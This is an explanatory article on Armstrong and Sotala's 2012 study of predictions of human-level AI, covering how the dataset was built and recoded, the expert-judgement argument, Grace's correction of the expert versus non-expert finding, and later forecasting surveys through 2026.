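# Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 Study of AI Timeline Predictions: Method, Findings and Corrections

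## The paper and its database of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is a study of predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, meaning a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. (Armstrong and Sotala call this "AI" but note that "AGI", artificial general intelligence, is the clearer modern term.) Such predictions go back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing estimated how well computers would be able to pass for human in conversation by 2000. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 existing predictions, without adding one of their own, and asked whether the people who made them showed any sign of knowing when AI would arrive.

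In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists, under a demanding definition based on professional work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of a year after 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, gave a median of 2047.

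In 2012 Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and Sotala worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong put the first results online that August. The paper followed in November at Beyond AI 2012, a conference in Pilsen on philosophical and interdisciplinary aspects of AI. The University of West Bohemia published it in the proceedings, *Beyond AI* (2012), edited by Romportl, Ircing and colleagues. Springer reprinted it in Romportl, Zackova and Kelemen's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which came out in August 2014 but has a 2015 copyright date, so some citations date the paper to 2015.

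Armstrong and Sotala argued from the psychology of expertise that predictions of when human-level AI will arrive should be poor, and they reported that the data supported this. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years, and they resembled both the dates given by non-experts and those in older predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast in every group was 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the Maes-Garreau law, the supposed tendency of people to predict that a technology they long for will arrive just before they expect to die. They concluded that anyone with a date in mind should be much less sure of it. The finding that experts and non-experts gave similar dates rests on an error. Katja Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Sotala accepted the correction in a 2016 post of the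 same title.

### Building the database

Luke Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for the data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature, Sotala sorted what they found into categories, and Armstrong turned the statements into dates. The search produced 257 predictions made since 1950. That number is large because Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that narrows what we should expect of the future, including plans for building an AI and philosophical arguments that computers cannot think because they have no bodies.

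Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave some kind of timeline. Armstrong first reported the results in a 2012 post, *AI timeline predictions*, where he wrote that the 95 "could be construed" as timelines and that very few named a year with a 50% chance attached. Some gave ranges, some were surveys of several experts, and others were about child-like AI or superintelligence.

Armstrong called the list "necessarily incomplete" in that post. Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) described the same work as an exhaustive search of the online literature. The first description is more accurate, since Muehlhauser, without searching systematically, later came across several qualifying forecasts that were not in the collection.

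The database leaves out people who said human-level AI was impossible, because they gave no date to record. Many people were ready to say this in the early decades of computing. Armstrong pointed out that they do not appear on his graphs, and that before the 1990s nobody in the data gave a date more than fifty years away. The early entries therefore make their period look more hopeful than it was.

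### From statements to dates

To compare the 95 statements Armstrong reduced each to a single year, the median date. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, set out his rules when he released the spreadsheet:

- A range became its midpoint, rounded down. A forecast of 2030 to 2045 would count as 2037.
- Where the predictor named a year with a 50% likelihood, Armstrong took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions he took the prediction of the median expert.
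- Where someone gave a date only for partial AI, or only for superintelligent AI, he let that date stand. Statements of these two sorts were few and about equally common, so he saw no reason to shift the dates one way or the other.

Every median date is therefore either a year the predictor gave or the midpoint of a range. Armstrong says he had to judge from the surrounding text whether phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" counted as ranges.

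Such a choice can move a prediction by decades. Suppose that two people write in the year 2000. One expects human-level AI "within about 100 years", which the midpoint rule can treat as a range from 2000 to 2100, giving 2050. The other expects it "in about 100 years", which gives 2100. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edition of the same data by Grace's research group, uses these two phrases to show that speakers who probably mean much the same thing may end up with entries 50 years apart. The same rule turns "within forty years" into a prediction of twenty years, which is awkward because the paper later reports a cluster of predictions at about that distance.

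Reducing even a careful forecast to a single year loses information. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if it came within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. A median date leaves out that condition.

Armstrong also did not sort the predictions by what each predictor meant by human-level AI. When asked about this after his Singularity Summit talk, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), he said he kept anything in the vicinity of AGI because, with so little data, he would have learned even less from narrower categories. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) quotes two AI researchers who gave the same interviewer different accounts of human-level AI. Pei Wang had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, though not necessarily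 with the same abilities. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do, which may or may not happen in the same decade as what Wang described.

In the talk, Armstrong called his coding "somewhat subjective". He published a second version of the spreadsheet without his median dates and invited others to produce their own, asking them to fix their criteria beforehand. The database includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer believed by 2012. By then his informal estimate, which he gave to the Summit audience, was an 80% chance that AGI would arrive in 5 to 100 years.

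### The re-edited data

AI Impacts took up the spreadsheet a few years later and cleaned it. The group removed:

- duplicates of one prediction from different sources
- repeat predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart
- survey results that stood in the list as if they were one person's forecast
- entries that did not seem to concern general AI
- some data that someone appeared to have collected in a biased way, where the bias was past correcting

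It also added predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The 95 entries became 65.

AI Impacts then recoded the statements, replacing the single median date with up to two years for each. The first is the earliest year from which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The second is the latest year at which the statement implies that it is still less likely than not. For "AI will arrive in about 2045", both years are 2045. For "AI will not be here by 2080", the second year is 2080 and the first is left blank.

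| Coding | Entries | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's median date, original data | 95 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's median date, edited data | 65 | 2030 | 2046 |
| AI Impacts: AI more likely than not from | 65 (where stated) | 2037 | 2067 |
| AI Impacts: AI less likely than not until | 65 (where stated) | 2033 | 2067 |

The means are nearly worthless because a few far-future predictions shift them so much. The medians are steadier: cleaning the data did not change Armstrong's, and the new coding moved it three to seven years later. Some of that shift may come from the new coding itself, which can record a later date than the predictor expects. Someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as expecting it from 3000, and someone who privately expects AI by 2020 but is asked only about 2060 is recorded as expecting it from 2060. The 2037 figure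 is therefore an upper bound on the year by which the typical predictor thought AI more likely than not.

A shift of at most seven years is small compared with the spread of the original predictions. Armstrong and colleagues put their standard deviation at 26 years, excluding dates beyond 2100. Cleaning and recoding the data therefore change the middle of the distribution relatively little. Whether the paper's findings also hold is unclear, because AI Impacts did not retest them on the 65 entries. Most of the findings depended on judging by eye whether two graphs looked alike, and AI Impacts thought its judgment might differ from Armstrong and Sotala's anyway.

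### Whose predictions they are

The sample is lopsided, and recoding the entries cannot fix that. Muehlhauser (2016), by then working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, re-examined the collection he had helped to commission. He found that three groups supply 46 of the 65 entries, about 70%. Five entries are forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971. Another 18 come from a close-knit set of futurists who formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity. The other 23 come from interviews that Alexander Kruel, himself a transhumanist, held in 2011 and 2012.

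Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier as well as Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But they answered roughly the same questions within about two years, so their forecasts resemble one small survey more than 23 separate publications. The futurists regularly wrote to and spoke with one another, so their 18 forecasts carry much less information than 18 from strangers would.

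Muehlhauser suspects that the searchers collected the predictions most accessible to them. They were contractors for MIRI, which had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's co-founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the 1990s futurists. Searchers from the machine-learning community might have compiled a rather different list. Coverage over time is also uneven, as the database nominally spans six decades but has very little from the middle two. Between 1971 and 1992 it has only three individual forecasts, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate computing power up to an estimate of the brain's.

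Much of the collection was also compiled without consulting the primary sources, and secondary sources on this subject are often wrong. In a 1970 article for *Life* magazine, for example, Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and many years later still called the quotation made up. The same article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. Grace lists Darrach among the predictors in the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala cite his article on their first page as an example of the belief that AI was imminent.

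More generally, published predictions are likely to lean early because people choose whether to publish a date, and those who think AI is near have more cause to speak up than those who think it is far away. This affects surveys less, because respondents are asked for a date. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar sorts of people and found that the survey dates were up to two decades later, and typically about one decade later. For instance, AI researchers in Kruel's interviews had a median of 2062, against 2051 for AI researchers in the collection of statements.

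The comparison is rough, as AI Impacts says. About half of the surveys showed no clear gap, and researchers working specifically on AGI gave a date two years earlier in Kruel's interviews than in the statements. Kruel's answers are counted among both the surveys and the statements. The largest difference, 23 years, comes from a survey of people mostly outside AI, and the collection of statements has very few such people for comparison. Armstrong and Sotala had tried a similar comparison and also found later dates in survey data, but they used a single survey of computer scientists from the early 1970s. AI Impacts thought that survey too old to settle much, since most of the statements were recent.

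If the gap is real, it limits how much bias can come from optimists being readier to speak up. AI Impacts estimates that this bias makes the median public statement less than a decade too early. It worries more about a bias that also affects surveys, because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. It guesses that this makes the median about two decades too early.

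## Why the authors expected experts to predict badly

More than half of Armstrong and Sotala's paper does not use the 95 dates. There, they draw on research on expert judgement to argue that anyone's predictions of when human-level AI will arrive would be unreliable, because people are bad at this kind of task.

Psychologists who studied decision-making had found experts biased and often wrong, while cognitive scientists had found them better than novices at almost everything. Armstrong and Sotala drew on Shanteau (1992), who argued in *Competence in experts* that the two groups had studied different kinds of experts. The psychologists had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists at people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on domain knowledge, psychological traits,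 cognitive skills, decision strategies and a suitable task. He thought earlier researchers had neglected the task.

Shanteau compared professions to see what their tasks had in common. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Those with real expertise included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts. Those who did poorly despite their experience included stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others.

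The table lists Shanteau's ten pairs of features. "Stimuli" are whatever the expert has to judge, such as a soil sample or a patient. Armstrong and Sotala reproduce all ten pairs but directly discuss only four in relation to AI. Entries that begin with "Paper" give their view. The other entries apply the criteria in the same way, but the verdicts are not theirs.

| Goes with good judgement | Goes with poor judgement | Applied to AI timelines |
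|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changeable stimuli | Unfavourable: methods, hardware and funding keep changing |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Paper: unclear which of the two this is |
| Experts agree on stimuli | Experts disagree on stimuli | Unfavourable: experts differ on what counts as human-level AI |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Unfavourable, if AI needs new ideas |
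| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Paper: favourable, and the only clearly favourable feature |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Unfavourable: human-level AI arrives for the first time only once |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Paper: unfavourable, and the most serious problem |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mostly unfavourable: data on computing power exist, but linking them to AI takes judgement |
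| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Paper: forecasters can break the problem up, but many do not |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Unfavourable in 2012: a few models existed, but no standard tools |

### Why feedback matters

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, while Klein had studied skilled ones, such as those of fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They wrote their article to find out where they disagreed, but they agreed on most points. Both accepted that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation reminds experts of earlier cases and they draw the answer from memory.

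For this to work, the situation must contain cues that reliably go with the outcome. The expert also needs long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback to learn the cues. One of their examples is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Sick infants show early signs, and a nurse sees many infants and soon finds out which were ill.

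People who predict when human-level AI will arrive don't get this kind of feedback. Someone who said in 1990 that it would arrive by 2010 had to wait twenty years to learn only that the date was wrong, and someone who predicts 2060 may not live to find out whether they were right.

Even with feedback, experts can't learn to predict well if there are no useful cues. Kahneman and Klein discuss a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experienced experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, so practice could not have helped. The arrival of AI may or may not be too complex in the same way. Computer speed could turn out to be a good cue to when AI will arrive, but nobody can check because there are no earlier arrivals to compare.

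Expertise in AI does not guarantee skill at predicting AI timelines either. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and they find that people are poor at telling which tasks they are skilled at. A researcher may be excellent at judging which experiment will work and have no idea when human-level AI will arrive, yet feel equally confident about both.

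Their article is about intuition, however, so it counts more heavily against dates that rest on a feeling than against dates worked out from data and stated assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala say that surprisingly many predictors did not break the problem down or build a model, and they cite Armstrong's own 2007 prediction as one that rested on feeling.

### Grind and insight

Many of the calculated dates came from trends in computing power. Armstrong and Sotala argue against these dates by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that people can be confident of achieving with enough hard work and money, while insight is a new and unexpected idea.

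Grind is fairly easy to predict. Project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, if they are not working on it themselves. Even for video games, which involve a lot of creative work, publishers' release dates are often too optimistic but seldom ridiculous. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, may be the best example, because it averages out the efforts of many engineers.

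Insights are much harder to predict. AI adds a further difficulty because nobody knows which ideas are missing, whereas a mathematician at least knows which statement needs a proof. The uncertainty would be smaller if any one of several ideas would be enough, but Armstrong and Sotala wanted good reasons before assuming that.

In a common argument that Armstrong and Sotala call "Moore's law hence AI", a forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs per second, or counts its neurons or synapses, works out when computers will match the number, and gives that year as the date of human-level AI. But a computer as fast as a brain won't have human-level intelligence unless someone knows what to run on it. The forecaster has to show that working this out takes no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out this step.

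Armstrong and Sotala put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that grind is enough to build AI, though they did not claim that AI needs insight. They thought whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer, was one of the few proposals to meet that burden. In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues add that the distinction between grind and insight is one of degree.

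### The Riemann hypothesis and the Millennium problems

Armstrong and Sotala chose two open problems as examples of insight. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 (the paper gives 1885), concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve such problems. Armstrong and Sotala ventured only that the Riemann hypothesis was probably not about to be solved, given its age.

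The Riemann Hypothesis remained unproven for another fourteen years. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checking programs and certified it as correct a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). P versus NP is still open.

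The date of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was as hard to foresee as the paper implies. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Many users do not keep their entries up to date, so he assumes that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%. After the announcement, the betting odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he also thinks that 5% had been too low. Such a large change suggests that the bettors had little evidence for their odds either before or after the announcement.

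Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would solve problems like these. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to solve one of the seven or substantially assist in solving one (LEAP, 2025). The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) and a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir's news summary of the results. On Metaculus, the forecast for isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) stood at 38% in late 2025.

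OpenAI's internal model solved the next one, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Events with a 20% chance do happen, so these results do not refute the panel's forecast. Still, the typical expert thought it much more likely that the decade would end without such a result, and the first came within about a year.

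The proof also makes it harder to separate grind from insight. According to Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then "far outpaced" him with steps that left him in awe. His timeline covers about six weeks. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) does not know how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill in using it and how much from better models and more computing power, but supposes that both contributed.

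If computing power can produce some insights, people who argue from hardware trends have a partial reply to Armstrong and Sotala, which is that the machines may help find the missing ideas. The reply is only partial because no one can test an idea about how to build human-level AI the way a computer can check a proof. The computer checks the proof line by line, so a model working on it can get quick and unequivocal feedback. Even where computation did produce the insight, hardly anyone had predicted when it would.

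### The remedies

Armstrong and Sotala thought that forecasters could do better by giving their work more of the features that Shanteau associated with good expert performance. They could break the problem into parts, practise on related tasks where feedback is available, and publish interim predictions that others can check before the main predicted date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had made such predictions, which gave readers some track record to judge him by.

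A prediction should also be something that events could contradict. Armstrong and Sotala extracted a testable claim even from an argument whose author had not offered one. The philosopher John Lucas, for example, argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its Gödel sentence, a certain statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replaced this with a weaker claim that is easier to test and more likely to be true: self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI, and its programmers will have to deal with them.

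Armstrong and Sotala propose testing a model for hidden assumptions by imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the model would still hold. The economist Robin Hanson had used the timing of past technological revolutions to argue that another was due. Armstrong and Sotala thought his model clashed with many plausible beliefs about how those revolutions came about. Moore's law did better on this test, as it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

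Armstrong and Sotala also prefer explicit models to bare judgement. The evidence for this is strong, but it comes from a different kind of problem. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians with simple formulas. The formulas were better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. But a formula has to be fitted to a body of similar cases, and it becomes obsolete if conditions change too much. Human-level AI has never arrived before, so there are no past cases to fit a formula to. A model of AI timelines is still useful because other people can see its assumptions and dispute them.

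Most of these steps make a prediction vaguer or more conditional, which Armstrong and Sotala accept. A date that holds only under certain assumptions doesn't cover futures in which those assumptions fail, so a forecaster who states the assumptions honestly will usually end up with wider error bars. The error bars should be wider still when a prediction depends on insight.

### How much the argument proves

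Shanteau's criteria help predict whether experts will perform well or badly, but not how large their errors will be. The criteria have no weights or scale, so nobody can use them to work out whether a typical predicted date for AI should be wrong by five years or by fifty. The evidence for them is also not closely related to AI prediction, since it comes from about twenty professions, and people in most of these judge similar cases repeatedly.

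AI Impacts made much the same objection in 2015. It accepted that AI seemed to have several features associated with poor prediction, but it had not investigated how inaccurate "poor" predictions are, or whether AI is really such a case. Experts predict chemical reactions and astronomical events well, and they predicted the existence of the Higgs boson, so a general distrust of experts is not enough to show that they predict AI badly. A set of predictions might still be informative even if its dates differ by a century and cannot all be right. AI Impacts guessed that AI predictions were less reliable than many other kinds, "though still potentially fairly informative".

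In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues applied their tools to five famous predictions about AI, and the results fit the criteria poorly. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, had divided the problem up well and knew from direct experience what computers could do, yet their hopes for rapid progress were badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade.

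A field can also gain features from the favourable column as it matures, and AI forecasting has begun to. Tetlock and Karger's panel makes precise, falsifiable forecasts every month, and researchers have started to score AI forecasts made since 2022 against what happened. Forecasters therefore get some of the feedback they lacked in 2012, though mostly about the near future. Kahneman and Klein say that finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but little on their long-term ones, and can become overconfident about the long-term ones. Similarly, someone who learns to predict next year's AI systems may become more confident about when human-level AI will arrive without becoming more accurate.

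## Whether experts and non-experts predict differently

If experts know something about when human-level AI will arrive, their dates should probably differ from those of people who know less. Armstrong and Sotala looked for such a difference by dividing the 95 predictions into expert and non-expert groups. They intended the expert group to include people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers and software developers, and the non-expert group to include journalists, other writers and amateurs. They reported 62 expert predictions and 33 non-expert ones.

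Armstrong and Sotala then plotted each group's time to AI, the number of years between when a prediction was made and its median date for AI. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two graphs looked "almost identical" to them, which they took as a strong hint that experts and non-experts arrive at their dates in similar ways. They concluded that experts showed no sign of adding any value.

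Armstrong and Sotala allowed that experts might be more accurate. Similar graphs for experts and non-experts can't rule this out, partly because people made the predictions in different years. A prediction of AI in twenty years meant 1980 if made in 1960 and 2030 if made in 2010, and so far only the first has turned out wrong.

The groups were also too small for a precise comparison. The two percentages differ by about 5 points. If all the entries were independent, the standard error of that gap would be √(0.34 × 0.66 / 62 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 33), or about 10 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 20 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with experts being anywhere from 26 points less likely to 15 points more likely than non-experts to choose this range. If the true gap were 15 points, a comparison of this size would miss it about 70% of the time. The real margin is probably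 wider, because the list contains duplicates and many of the predictors influenced one another.

### The misread column

In 2016 Grace pointed out the more basic problem that the public spreadsheet has no column for expertise. It has eight columns for how a person arrived at a prediction: outside view (comparison with similar cases), causal model, non-causal model, philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, restatement and unclear.

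Grace concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had read the "expert authority" column as "expert". That column marks 62 predictions and leaves 33 unmarked, the same numbers as in the paper, and no other column could plausibly have been the one they used. Sotala agreed that this was the likely source of the error. Grace doesn't remember exactly how she noticed it, but she guesses that she wanted to see how the finding would look after AI Impacts had cleaned the data, and couldn't find the column she needed.

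Judging by the comments in the spreadsheet, she thinks "expert authority" covers predictions that experts make from intuition alone and predictions that non-experts base on what experts think. The supposed non-experts were therefore a mixture of real non-experts and experts who had given a model or an argument. This is odd by the paper's own standards, because Armstrong and Sotala recommend that experts present a model.

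The column tracks expertise only loosely. The "expert" group leaves out the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, as well as Kevin Warwick, who works on cybernetics. It includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article contained the quotation that Minsky disowned. Five people appear in both groups: Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Mentioning hardware trends could be enough to move Kurzweil from one group to the other, though his predicted date is nearly the same whether or not he mentions them.

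People who appear in both groups account for only a little over 10% of the data. Grace counted about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, though she had not checked everyone's expertise. If those ten were split evenly, about 8% of the "experts" and 15% of the "non-experts" would be misclassified, which would shrink a real difference between the groups by about a quarter but not hide it completely. Still, Grace thought the groups matched actual expertise too poorly for the result to tell us much about experts.

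Armstrong and Sotala accidentally found that predictions that rely on expert authority look much like other predictions. Grace doubts this finding means much, because whether people give reasons along with a date seems fairly random.

### Regrouping the predictors

Grace had hoped to classify all the predictors properly and repeat the analysis, but she ran out of time and published the correction so that nobody would rely on the finding in the meantime. Instead, she used AI Impacts' edited data, which sorts people into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others. Armstrong then calculated how far ahead each group expected human-level AI. The table combines his percentages with the medians AI Impacts found for predictions made since 2000.

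| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median year (since 2000) | Number of people (since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |

Armstrong concluded that AGI researchers were optimistic, much like futurists, and that the others were pessimistic. He also called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages fit counts of 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others, in which case the 13% in the bottom row would represent one person.

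These counts allow a rough repeat of the original comparison. If only the two groups of researchers count as experts, 13 out of 35 experts (37%) predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, against 8 out of 23 futurists and others (35%). The published result might therefore have looked much the same with the correct column. If futurists also count as experts, the figures become 40% for experts and 13% for non-experts. The result depends on how futurists are classified, and even the larger gap is weak evidence because it leaves only eight people in the non-expert group.

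The clearest difference among experts is between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Since 2000, the AGI researchers' median predicted date has been 18 years earlier. For almost any year this century, the share who expected human-level AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher among AGI researchers. In Kruel's interviews, which are also part of this collection, the two groups' medians were 31 years apart.

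AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier, which would explain part of the gap. The gap also does not show which group knows more, since AGI researchers may have been optimists before they entered the field. Among other AI researchers, about as many expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years as expected it more than 75 years ahead.

### Non-experts who follow experts

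Even if experts and non-experts gave the same dates, this would not show that the experts were ignorant. The non-experts may have taken their dates from experts, as someone might repeat a meteorologist's forecast.

A reader raised this objection in a 2012 online discussion of the paper. The reply was that predictors very rarely cite one another and that many of the dates looked like individual guesses. The reader was not convinced, because people also pick up ideas from background reading. He had collected forecasts of that year's US election, which would have looked independent to anyone who didn't know that the forecasters all read each other's blogs. Another participant remembered that many non-experts in the database had based their dates on what experts said.

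The "expert authority" column gives some support to the idea that non-experts copied experts, since Grace reads it as including non-experts who relied on experts. Those people were counted as experts, which would make it even harder to tell whether the two groups differ. But not all non-experts can have been copying, because in AI Impacts' data the people who were neither researchers nor futurists gave much later dates than the researchers did.

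### A finding that outlived its correction

People still cite the original claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues repeat that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' and don't mention the correction. They cite the Springer reprint, which came out almost two years before Grace's post.

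Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and each of the four co-authors then checked every reference. Checking a reference can confirm that the paper contains the quotation, as it does here, but can easily miss a correction on another website.

The mistake does little to weaken RAND's advice that decision-makers should not rely on specific years, because Sarma and colleagues have other reasons for it. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, and small changes in a model's assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues also say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, and superforecasters, who are good at forecasting. There is now some evidence on that, though mostly from questions about the near future.

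### Who forecasts better

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as shorter-term developments that could be scored sooner. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, so the organisers could check those forecasts for accuracy, which Armstrong and Sotala, who could only compare predictions, could not do.

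According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like being at the 3rd percentile.

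Expertise did help on these questions. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many questions suited such rules because they asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not clearly beat extending the trend.

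The groups tied overall but differed on AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
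| Result on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have been more optimistic about technology in general. Forecasts about climate technology suggest that optimism explains at least part of the difference. Experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the cost of green hydrogen, which they expected to fall more than it did.

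### What different groups expect now

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a much better test of whether groups expect different things. It asks everyone the same precisely worded questions at the same time, rather than relying on scattered statements from six decades. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to represent the US population.

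In the first three rounds, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. For example, 23% of experts but only 6% of the public thought that AI would essentially master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. But individual views overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert is only 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. Nobody could reliably see a difference that small by comparing graphs of 62 and 33 predictions.

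Superforecasters did not differ significantly from experts in 69% of forecasts, and where the two groups did differ, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The experts' field made hardly any difference. The institute compared each pair of fields on each relevant question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Economists were not reliably more sceptical than computer scientists, nor were people in the AI industry reliably more optimistic.

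By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer always expected slower progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimate of how much AI would affect society by 2040, and their increase was about twice as large as the experts'. The public had barely changed its estimate.

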